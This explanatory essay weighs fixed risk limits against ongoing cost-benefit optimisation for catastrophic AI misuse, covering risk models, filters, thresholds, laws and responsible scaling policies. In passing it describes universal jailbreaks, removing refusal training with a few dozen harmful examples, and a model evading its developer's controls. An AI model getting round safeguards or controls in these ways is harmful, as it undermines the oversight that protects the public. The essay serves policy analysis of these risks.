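# How much catastrophic misuse risk to tolerate from AI: fixed limits or continuing cost-benefit optimisation

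## What residual misuse risk is and what a standard for it must decide

Residual misuse risk is the risk that people will use an AI model to cause serious harm despite its developer's safeguards. It matters most for general-purpose models, the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the knowledge that makes them useful to a doctor or a security engineer can also help an attacker. Developers can lower the risk by refusing more requests, checking who their users are or holding a model back. They cannot eliminate it while still offering the model, so somebody has to decide how much to accept, and researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how to make that decision.

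A developer might have a finished model that could give real help with biological weapons. Its safeguards stop most attempts to get that help, but testers still occasionally get through. A stricter filter would stop more attempts, but it would also turn away virologists, vaccine developers and students, whose questions often look like an attacker's. The developer can launch with the current filter, launch with the stricter one, limit sensitive answers to researchers whose identity it has verified, or delay the launch.

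### The terms

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause mass deaths or damage on a similar scale, but there is no agreed threshold for it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites an earlier definition that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count under both state laws but, on deaths alone, would not meet the earlier definition.

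A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse, running classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring accounts or checking identities. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. Feakins and colleagues outline how residual risk arises in the biological case. The training data include relevant science, which the developer cannot fully remove because there is too much data. Refusal training prevents some misuse, and further guardrails catch part of what it misses. Safety engineers assign the remaining risk to a named "risk owner", who must either accept it or spend more on reducing it.

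Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when a model helps. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which OpenAI separated two forms of uplift, wider access to known biological threats and help in developing new ones. The first mainly concerns novices, who are numerous and most of whom fail, and the second mainly concerns the few trained teams, who could do far more damage.

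Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether the baseline should be a world without current AI systems, one with competitors' systems, or one that also includes the company's own earlier models. If a company compares each model with its last one, every release can look harmless even as total risk rises. If companies include the models they expect from rivals in the baseline, each can act recklessly because it expects the others to. For its biological threshold, OpenAI avoids a shifting baseline by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

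### A simple model of the risk

Published models of misuse share a basic shape. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of a success, subtract the same product for a world without AI, and add up the results over all the routes to harm. It helps to split the chance of success in two, so that the safeguards have a term of their own:

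$$R = \sum_i N_i \times q_i \times \Delta p_i \times H_i$$

Here $i$ runs over types of actor, such as lone novices, trained teams and states. $N_i$ is the number of attempts per year, $q_i$ the chance that such an actor gets the model's help despite the safeguards, $\Delta p_i$ how much that help raises the chance of success, and $H_i$ the harm if the attempt succeeds. The sum $R$ is the marginal residual risk, in expected harm per year.

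As an invented example, suppose 100 novices a year make a serious attempt, 5% of them get past the safeguards, the help adds one percentage point to their chance of success, and a success kills 1,000 people. That gives 100 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 50 expected deaths a year. This is an average: there would be about one additional successful attack every twenty years, and none in most years. A stricter filter that lets only 1% through would reduce the expected deaths to 10 a year.

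The formula holds attempts and harm fixed, but a capable model might lead more people to try or make a successful attack worse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) works through nine attack scenarios and finds that the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contribute to the increase in risk, with no single factor driving it. The formula also covers only the actors and routes that somebody has thought of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature and say that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

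The term $\Delta p$ also covers several stages of an attack. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues count six, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. Improving a stage at which novices already succeed half the time can at most double the product, however good the AI model's advice. If the physical stages stay very hard, large gains in information may therefore add little to the absolute probability of success. They caution that attackers can often choose among several ways of obtaining materials or delivering an agent, so a risk model that allows for only one way will underestimate the risk.

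Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat $q$ more realistically, as a cost in time. A red team, meaning people paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long that takes. An attacker who needs those answers now reaches any given chance of success later than before. With $a$ attempts a year, damage $D$ per success, $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, the yearly risk is

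$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt.$$

The developer computes expected damage twice, once with the success curve for the safeguarded model and once with the curve for a world without the model. The difference is the uplift in expected damage. On this account, a safeguard can work without being unbreakable if breaking it takes more time than most attackers will spend. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

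The developer has a firm grip on only part of this:

| Term | Who can change it | How anyone knows its value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts ($N$) | Mainly police and intelligence services; the developer a little, by banning and reporting users | Expert judgement and government intelligence |
| Getting help past the safeguards ($q$) | The developer | Red-team tests and logs, which show blocked requests better than missed ones |
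| Added chance of success ($\Delta p$) | The developer, through what the model learns; others, through controls on materials | Capability tests, trials with people, expert judgement |
| Harm per success ($H$) | Mainly public health services and other defenders | Expert judgement and past events |

Information is split in the same way. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they want.

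### What safeguards cost

A filter has to trade missed attacks against false alarms, and false alarms can pile up quickly because attackers are rare. If one biology request in 100,000 comes from an attacker and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it refuses about a thousand legitimate requests for every malicious one it sees. (These numbers are invented too; the real ratio is unknown.)

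The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the other drawbacks of safeguards. Screening every request with a second language model uses computing power and slows responses. Purpose-built classifiers run faster but take longer to develop, and the simplest detectors, which monitor the model's internal activity, generally need retraining for each new version. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than software, but they are slow and they read what users may have thought was private. According to the Forum, removing everything with a possible harmful use from the training data would severely degrade a model for legitimate science, medicine and security.

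Blocking legitimate users can also increase risk. A virologist blocked by the filter may be working on a vaccine, and a security engineer may be looking for the same software flaw as an attacker. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls restrictions on a model's abilities blunt instruments because a model that knows less virology is less useful both to a bioterrorist and to scientists fighting disease. Lost defensive work raises $H$ in the formula, so a developer that counts only the fall in $q$ will overestimate how much its filter reduces risk.

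Access for verified researchers reduces the conflict but does not end it. It requires identity checks, excludes people who cannot easily prove their credentials, and creates a group of accounts worth stealing.

### Hosted models and released weights

Everything so far assumes that the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the developer's computers and users reach it over the internet. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Bernardi and colleagues count innovation, outside scrutiny and less concentration of power among the benefits. But publishing the weights also lets small teams remove the safeguards cheaply. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo a model's refusal training.

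The larger difference is that the host of a model can respond when a safeguard fails, while a developer that has released the weights can neither recall the copies other people hold nor tighten their safeguards. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that keeps testing after launch and commits to correcting problems within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks every harmful answer) becomes available, and the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit. A month is quick enough in that case, but it would be far too slow for an attack that needed only a few days of help. A developer that releases weights has to get the decision right at release, allowing for attackers and methods that may not exist yet.

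Anterola and colleagues express the difference as an exposure factor that multiplies the added harm. The factor is 1 for public access to a hosted model, lower for restricted access, and can be above 1 for released weights. In their illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep added harm under a billion dollars a year. They chose the inputs themselves and offer the percentage as a target for auditors to test.

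Hosting is no guarantee either. Users find jailbreaks, and thieves or insiders can turn a hosted model into a released one.

### Thresholds, and two rival standards

Three kinds of threshold appear in laws and company policies. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The number is easy to check but is a weak indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer study.

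A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which specified safeguards become mandatory. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Anthropic's lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Developers can test for these abilities, but the results are not always clear. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold.

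A risk limit sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies have mostly not set such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades company policies, treats one developer's capability thresholds as "proto risk tolerances" and gives them zero for quantification because they contain no probabilities. A risk model links capability thresholds to risk limits, because one can use it to work back from a limit to the capability at which an AI model would breach that limit unless safeguards improve.

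Capability thresholds and risk limits are both fixed limits, and the dispute is over whether such limits should bind developers. A fixed limit is set in advance, and a developer may not proceed while its model exceeds it, whatever the benefit. Under continuing optimisation, no level of risk is fixed beforehand, and the developer keeps choosing the safeguards whose risk reduction justifies their cost.

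In the invented example, either standard can be the stricter one. With a limit of 20 expected deaths a year, the developer must install the stricter filter, which cuts expected deaths from 50 to 10, however much research it blocks. Optimisation weighs the 40 deaths averted against the research lost, and might leave the risk at 50. But if a further measure would halve the remaining 10 while blocking little research, optimisation requires it, even though the limit has already been met.

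### What any standard has to settle

Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs behind any acceptable level of risk, including how to weigh harm against benefit. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths and measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor guide for AI if much of its value lies in scientific advances that never appear in anyone's accounts. A standard must also decide whether a thousand deaths at once, every twenty years, weigh the same as fifty every year. Multiplying the probability of an event by its death toll treats them as equal, but many regulators set separate limits for events that kill many people.

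A standard must decide how to treat the burdens of mitigation. It can ignore them once a limit is set, let them determine how much mitigation is required, or consider them only when the risk is below a limit. The ALARP rule in British industrial safety takes the third approach, allowing an operator to refuse a further safeguard only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The standard must also decide whose burdens count. Slower answers affect the company and its customers, while blocking a vaccine project affects people who may never have heard of the model.

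The last of the three, uncertainty, may matter most, because multiplying the terms compounds their errors. Suppose the number of attempts and the added chance of success could each be three times higher or lower than the best guess. The 10 expected deaths under the stricter filter could then be anything from about 1 to 90. The model meets a limit of 20 on the central estimate but far exceeds it at the upper end. The same uncertainty affects optimisation, since the 40 deaths averted, which must be weighed against the filter's cost, could be 4 or 360. Clymer and colleagues warn against too much caution, because assessments that use pessimistic assumptions throughout risk "crying wolf" and burdening developers for nothing.

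## The case for fixed limits

A developer that releases a capable model accepts some risk of misuse, whether or not it has worked out how much. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that an attacker acquires a biological weapon with its model's help. The company may never have written that figure down, and the people who would die in the attack have not agreed to it. Supporters of fixed limits want somebody to choose the figure openly before the release decision and keep to it even if the model proves very useful.

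Governments and companies have endorsed the general idea. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds too. The companies could define their thresholds by capabilities or by estimates of risk, and most chose capabilities.

### Five arguments for risk limits

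Koessler and colleagues argue for stating limits in terms of risk mainly because deaths and damage are what the public cares about. These harms fall mostly on people outside the company. A capability threshold is a proxy for these harms, and a developer can choose the wrong one, restricting a harmless ability while overlooking a dangerous one.

A common unit should also make safety spending more consistent. A company with one capability threshold for biology and another for cyberattacks may have set them at very different levels of risk without realising it. If it states both limits in expected deaths or dollars, it can see the mismatch. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimating the risks would achieve this even without a limit. The point slightly favours optimisation, because a company gets the most safety per dollar by spending wherever the next dollar reduces risk most, and equal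 limits do not guarantee that.

Limits also give estimates a consequence. Without one, a company can commission a careful risk assessment, discuss it and release the model anyway.

Developers may also be tempted to reason backwards from the decision they want. By the time a developer has a risk estimate, it has usually trained the model and may have a launch date and a competitor to worry about. Almost any estimate can look acceptable under those conditions. If the limit was chosen earlier, the developer no longer has to decide how much risk is acceptable, although, as Koessler and colleagues admit, it has more reason to produce a low estimate.

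Finally, a risk limit lets companies choose their own safeguards. A rule that requires a particular kind of classifier could be out of date within a year, whereas a company under a risk limit can switch to anything that works better or costs less. But a risk limit is harder to enforce, because the regulator has to check each company's risk estimate and may have to produce its own.

Continuing optimisation shares some of these advantages, since an optimiser can also count deaths directly and leave the choice of safeguards open. The two approaches differ mainly when a model is both risky and valuable. Under optimisation, a large enough benefit can justify any risk, and the people estimating the benefit often work for the company that wants to launch the model. A fixed limit applies however large the benefit is, so nobody gains by exaggerating it.

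### Four arguments against, and a cautious verdict

Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the strongest objection. Assessors have few past incidents to learn from, so they depend on models and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare catastrophes and for routes to harm that nobody has foreseen.

A second objection is that AI models, like electricity, have too many uses to foresee, and that the supplier is not responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues accept part of this. Courts do not hold people liable for everything they help to cause, and a regulator would likewise have to specify which harms count. They think a limit on the developer is easiest to justify where a single event could do large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the user. A mass-casualty attack planned with a general-purpose assistant fits that description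 well.

A company that knows the limit can also adjust its assumptions until its estimate meets it. In the invented example from the previous section, 100 serious attempts a year led to 50 expected deaths, against a limit of 20. If the company assumes 35 attempts instead, the estimate falls to 17.5, and outsiders would struggle to prove the assumption wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest having external assessors each judge only one stage of an attack, such as acquiring or releasing the agent, which makes the total harder to manipulate.

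The remaining objection to fixed limits is moral. Choosing an acceptable level of risk means deciding what a life is worth, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be when the facts are unclear, and people will not agree on the answers. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model.

They conclude that risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. A company could even keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, because it judges the capability very beneficial or the estimates unreliable.

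This is much weaker than a fixed limit, because decision-makers can weigh the benefit that a limit was meant to exclude. Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and to use risk limits to help set those thresholds. They would give risk limits more weight as estimates improve.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

A company or regulator first sets a risk limit, then builds a model of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and works backwards to the level of ability at which the harm would exceed the limit.

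In the invented example, with 100 attempts a year, 1,000 deaths per success and filters that let through 5% or 1% of attackers, expected deaths per year depend on how much the AI model's help adds to an attacker's chance of success:

| Added chance of success | Current filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | 10 | 2 |
| 1 percentage point | 50 | 10 |
| 3 percentage points | 150 | 30 |

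With a limit of 20 deaths, the current filter is adequate until the added chance reaches 0.4 percentage points. Above that the developer needs the stricter filter, and above 2 points neither filter is enough. These two figures are the capability thresholds, but the developer still has to find test results that correspond to them, for instance by comparing how novices perform on safe laboratory tasks with and without the model.

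The thresholds depend on the accuracy of the other inputs. With 300 attempts a year instead of 100, the thresholds would fall to about 0.13 and 0.67 points. But leaving out likelihood can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how probable that was.

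In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive thresholds for the whole industry. For cyberattacks, they propose requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, within a fixed computing budget, at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. Two models released in April 2026 had already crossed this threshold. They chose any non-zero rate because a specific one, such as 5%, would be easier to dispute. They also state that the threshold would stand even if their estimates of expected harm changed, so they did not really derive it from a risk limit. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

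### What makes a limit checkable

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour specifies both the kind of failure and the unit of exposure, so engineers who disagree about whether an aircraft meets it are at least estimating the same risk.

Nobody can test a new aircraft for a billion hours, because a fleet of 1,000, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk of failure from the failure rates of individual parts, which they can test, and accident records later show whether such calculations were sound. Maritime regulators borrowed from aviation when setting their own limits, partly because it had "good statistical data". Aviation certification also applies to a particular design. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) points out that aviation has no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle.

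A limit on AI misuse would need the same precision. Koessler and colleagues list what it has to specify, starting with the scenarios it covers. A limit that covers fewer scenarios should be lower. American launch regulators, for example, once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The limit must also specify a period. A yearly limit fits the way companies plan, but a biological weapon may take several years to build. Because people use these models everywhere, the limit may have to count harm anywhere in the world. A limit on marginal risk must also fix the baseline, so that the baseline does not rise with each new release.

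Failure rates are harder to establish by testing for AI safeguards than for aircraft components. Components fail at rates that do not depend on anyone's intent, whereas attackers look for the weakest safeguard and share what they learn. A filter that stopped 99% of attempts last month may stop far fewer after somebody publishes a way around it.

### Who should choose the number

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, accuse AI developers of discarding the risk limits established for earlier dangerous technologies and substituting their own tolerances, which the developers justify by citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy experts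 should only quantify a risk, leaving society's decision-makers to choose how much of it to accept.

Khlaaf and West think that AI companies now both set their own safety limits and argue that they have met them, and that a change in vocabulary hides this. In traditional safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a limit derived from what society will tolerate. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses safety cases to set the limit.

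Khlaaf and West write about AI in defence and critical infrastructure, where established limits did exist. Their charge that developers discarded such limits is harder to apply to the misuse of general-purpose assistants, which had no established limit. They note that governments have yet to agree on tolerances for AI. Their complaint that companies are making a public decision in private applies much better to these assistants. But so does their insistence that engineers can judge safety only for a specific use, which is a reason not to set a single risk limit for a general-purpose model. A limit on misuse would have to cover a defined scenario, such as novices trying to produce a known pathogen.

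In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Deepika Raman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity also argue that industry should not set tolerances alone. Tolerance for risk differs between institutions and countries, and infrastructure damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one. The paper cites a survey by Uuk and colleagues (2024) in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately after a threshold is breached.

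The Berkeley proposals deal with uncertainty by setting limits early. If the danger is "severe" risk, the threshold should be "substantial" risk, one level below. For models whose weights the developer plans to publish, it might be halfway to the ability of a human expert. A developer could also have to show that the upper end of its estimate, not just the average, is under the threshold. Raman and colleagues, writing in February 2025, would set some thresholds without counting safeguards, because attackers could then get around nearly all safeguards. Such a threshold limits inherent risk, so a developer could not meet it by adding a better filter.

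Advocates of fixed limits do not want every measurable increase in risk to count as a breach, because that would punish developers who look hard for small effects and find them. They think small increases should lead to more testing and work on safeguards.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Raman and colleagues place the intolerable threshold where a model is substantially more useful to an attacker than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. They admit that this might classify a model as intolerable even if its users had almost no chance of obtaining the materials, but they accept this because nobody can estimate that chance reliably. The word "substantially" is a bigger problem, because they ask for thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer, and theirs does not meet that standard. *Open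 Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticises the term "meaningful uplift" in existing definitions because, although it identifies the right worry, it gives no number that anyone could enforce consistently.

### A ceiling for people who never consented

Many supporters of fixed limits also have a moral reason for them, which would apply even if companies estimated costs and benefits honestly. The people who would die in a biological attack may not be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker. They did not agree to the risk and cannot opt out of it. If the only test is whether total benefits exceed total harms, a profitable or useful enough model could justify exposing them to any level of danger. Supporters who take a rights-based view hold that each person is owed a limit on that danger, however much other people gain.

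Raman and colleagues come close to this when they write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could justify abandoning reasonable efforts to avoid them, though they allow regulators to weigh benefits at lower levels of risk. Existing rules sometimes reflect a similar concern for particular people. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. They also observe that risk limits are usually based more on overall welfare than on rights, and that regulators rarely say which ethical principle they follow.

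One objection to a right not to be put at risk without consent is that everyone imposes some risk on others without asking, as drivers do every day. A right to face no risk at all would forbid almost everything, so the ceiling must be above zero, and the idea of a right is not enough to set its level. Another objection is that people harmed by the ceiling have claims too. If a filter delays a vaccine, some of those who die waiting for it did not consent either. A defender of the ceiling can answer that helping an attacker is worse than failing to help a patient, but an optimiser who counts all deaths equally will not accept that.

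A cap on each individual's risk would do very little to limit catastrophic misuse, except for people in especially exposed places. Many regulators cap the risk to any one person at one in a million per year. Across roughly eight billion people, that would permit 8,000 expected deaths a year. The 50 deaths in the invented example amount to about six in a billion per person, far below the cap.

A limit on societal risk, the probability of a single event that kills many people, would restrict it. According to Khlaaf and West, Starr thought that democracies use a mixture of individual and societal standards. But a limit on societal risk rests at least partly on the extra harm that disasters do, such as damage to institutions and public trust. The rights argument supports having some ceiling, but justifying one low enough to matter also requires these other considerations.

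### How laws write limits

The EU AI Act comes close to requiring a limit on risk but does not set the level. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as of July 2026, providers of high-risk AI systems must reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgement. It does require testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, and it covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable" according to precaution, proportionality and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which would bring costs back into the judgement.

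Article 9 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use. General-purpose models come under separate rules and a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the Code's safety chapter commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to develop, release or use a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must be measurable, refer to model capabilities and be set in advance. Setting criteria in advance addresses the problem of reasoning backwards, but providers still choose the acceptable level themselves, so the Code does not resolve Khlaaf and West's complaint.

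American laws contain numerical thresholds, such as 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident in California's SB 53. But Anterola and colleagues note that the law penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. A developer whose framework tolerates a high chance of such an incident could therefore comply by following that framework.

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill with the same figures, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* traces the wording to California's laws. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of harm on that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. According to CNA's *Anthropic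 quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could suspend it.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. The draft would override some state rules. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft and notes that recently disclosed incidents at the leading companies have not caused harm on the scale the bill specifies.

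These American figures define how severe an outcome must be before the law applies, but a risk limit also needs a maximum probability. Suppose one model creates a one-in-ten chance this year of an attack that kills 60 people, and another creates a one-in-ten-million chance of the same attack. A severity threshold does not distinguish between them. Without a maximum probability, the limit could exclude nearly every capable model or almost none, depending on whether any chance at all is too much or only near-certainty counts.

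| Rule | Severity | Likelihood | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Loss of continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour | Regulator |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | No number | No number | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer, if at all | Developer |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | No number | Developer, through its framework |
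| Anthropic's draft bill | Same as SB 53 | "Foreseeable, imminent" | Judge, case by case |

The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft suggests a likelihood threshold close to certainty. In the invented example, the current filter leads to about one extra attack every twenty years, each killing 1,000 people, which is far above the severity line. Yet nobody could call the attack imminent in any given month, so a judge might find no ground for blocking the model. The draft reads more like an emergency power than a limit on residual risk.

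A severity line is still useful, because it defines the outcomes whose probability developers need to estimate. A complete limit would also set a maximum probability, such as a one-in-10,000 chance per year, for each model, of an incident that kills more than 50 people. That figure is debatable, but a limit of this form could rule a model out, which a severity line alone cannot do.

Using the dollar figure as an annual total would be a mistake in the other direction, because a model could add billions in losses over a year without contributing to any catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues compare their yearly estimates of cyber harm with a billion dollars, but warn that most of their total comes from ordinary crimes such as phishing.

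### Is any number arbitrary?

These figures have varied in ways that weaken confidence in them. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*, and the resulting act uses 50. Limits in older industries differ by much more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. British regulators treat anything above one in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators set that limit at one in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels.

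Even the British figure would be extremely strict for AI. It corresponds to 0.1 expected deaths a year from attacks of that size, compared with 20 under the invented limit. This comparison is rough, because the British rule covers one activity in one country, but it shows how much a limit can change depending on where its number comes from.

Supporters of fixed limits reply that a company that releases a model accepts some probability of disaster, even if it never states a number. Cost-benefit optimisation also needs numbers for the value of a life and the benefits of research. People can at least argue about a published limit. A limit also doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful, just as a speed limit of 50 would work about as well at 48 or 53.

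That is a fair answer to objections about small differences, such as 50 deaths versus 100, but it does not justify picking a figure from a range that spans a factor of 100,000, since one end might permit every model and the other none. Regulators in other industries have narrowed the range by looking at risks people accept in daily life, by copying another industry or, less often, by analysing costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a cost-benefit analysis because its benefits resemble no other industry's. The limit would then itself come from an optimisation, done once, in advance and preferably by a public body. It would still be a fixed limit because the developer could not redo the calculation when a valuable model exceeded it.

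### No reason to go below the line

In the invented example, once the stricter filter has cut expected deaths to 10, the limit gives the developer no reason to install a cheap further safeguard. The developer could even loosen the filter until nearly twice as many attackers got through and still comply.

The problem grows with the number of developers. Ten companies that each stay just under 20 expected deaths could together account for almost 200. A regulator could divide an overall limit among them, but would then have to decide how to treat new entrants and whether a company with a safer model could sell its unused share.

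Supporters can respond by adding more thresholds. Koessler and colleagues describe schemes with an upper limit that no benefit can override, a middle range in which developers must take specified measures, and a lower level at which they need do nothing more. The Berkeley proposal to investigate small increases in capability is similar. EU law already goes beyond a single threshold. Article 9 requires residual risk to be acceptable, and also requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible".

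All of these concede that a limit on its own is incomplete. In the middle range, somebody still has to decide which measures are worth taking, usually by comparing their costs with the lives they would save. A limit can stop people from using that comparison to justify a risk above the line.

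## The case for continuing optimisation

Supporters of continuing optimisation want decision-makers to weigh a model's benefits, which a fixed limit leaves out. Suppose two models each leave 25 expected deaths a year after safeguards, slightly above the invented limit of 20. Vaccine laboratories depend on one of them, while the other writes somewhat better advertising copy than its predecessor. The limit blocks both. An optimiser would keep the first if the vaccines save more lives than the attacks take, and might refuse to release the second even at 15 deaths, because its benefits are too small to justify the danger. Optimisers conclude that nobody can call a level of risk acceptable without knowing what benefits come with it and what would have to be given up to reduce it.

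Limits also go out of date. A new jailbreak appears, a better classifier makes a safeguard cheap to run, or DNA suppliers start screening their orders, and each of these changes how much protection a model needs. Revising a limit can be slow even when no law prevents it. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that he began pushing for a rewrite of Anthropic's voluntary safety framework in February 2025. Anthropic released the rewrite a year later, although it had always been free to change the framework.

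A limit can also misdirect effort. It gives a developer no reason to reduce risk below it, and it can demand too much of a developer just above it. If the limit is 20 deaths, a developer whose estimate is 21 has to prevent one more at any price, even if spending the same money on detecting cyberattacks would save ten people.

"Benefit" can mean two things in this argument. A public body would count everyone's gains and losses, including those of patients waiting for a vaccine. A company may only ask how much risk it can remove for a given loss of revenue or speed. Karnofsky defends the company version and wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He says he gives business goals no value in themselves, but that balancing them against safety reduces more risk in practice than refusing to balance them.

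### Karnofsky's case against preset thresholds

In 2023 Karnofsky helped METR, which evaluates AI models, develop the idea of company policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its version of such a policy. He writes in a personal capacity, and takes much of the responsibility for moving the company away from preset thresholds that implied it would pause if its safeguards fell short.

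He objects that a burdensome requirement that protects little takes the employees who care most about safety away from better projects, since they usually handle compliance. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording and forget its purpose. If enough people come to see safety rules as pointless, they may turn against all of them.

Karnofsky says one of Anthropic's thresholds did a lot of good. It required models that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons to strongly resist jailbreaks, which took cooperation from many teams with other priorities. They had to build classifiers into the production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get the partners that host the models to run the same checks. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without a published goal, though he is unsure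 the goal deserved so much effort.

Information security went less well. The company concentrated on protecting model weights from theft, especially by restricting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that it neglected duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

Karnofsky thinks the next thresholds did real harm. They covered more advanced help with weapons and the automation of AI research, and people generally took them to require defences against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the defences in that time without halting or drastically slowing development. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, a great sacrifice that he thinks would have brought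 little public benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

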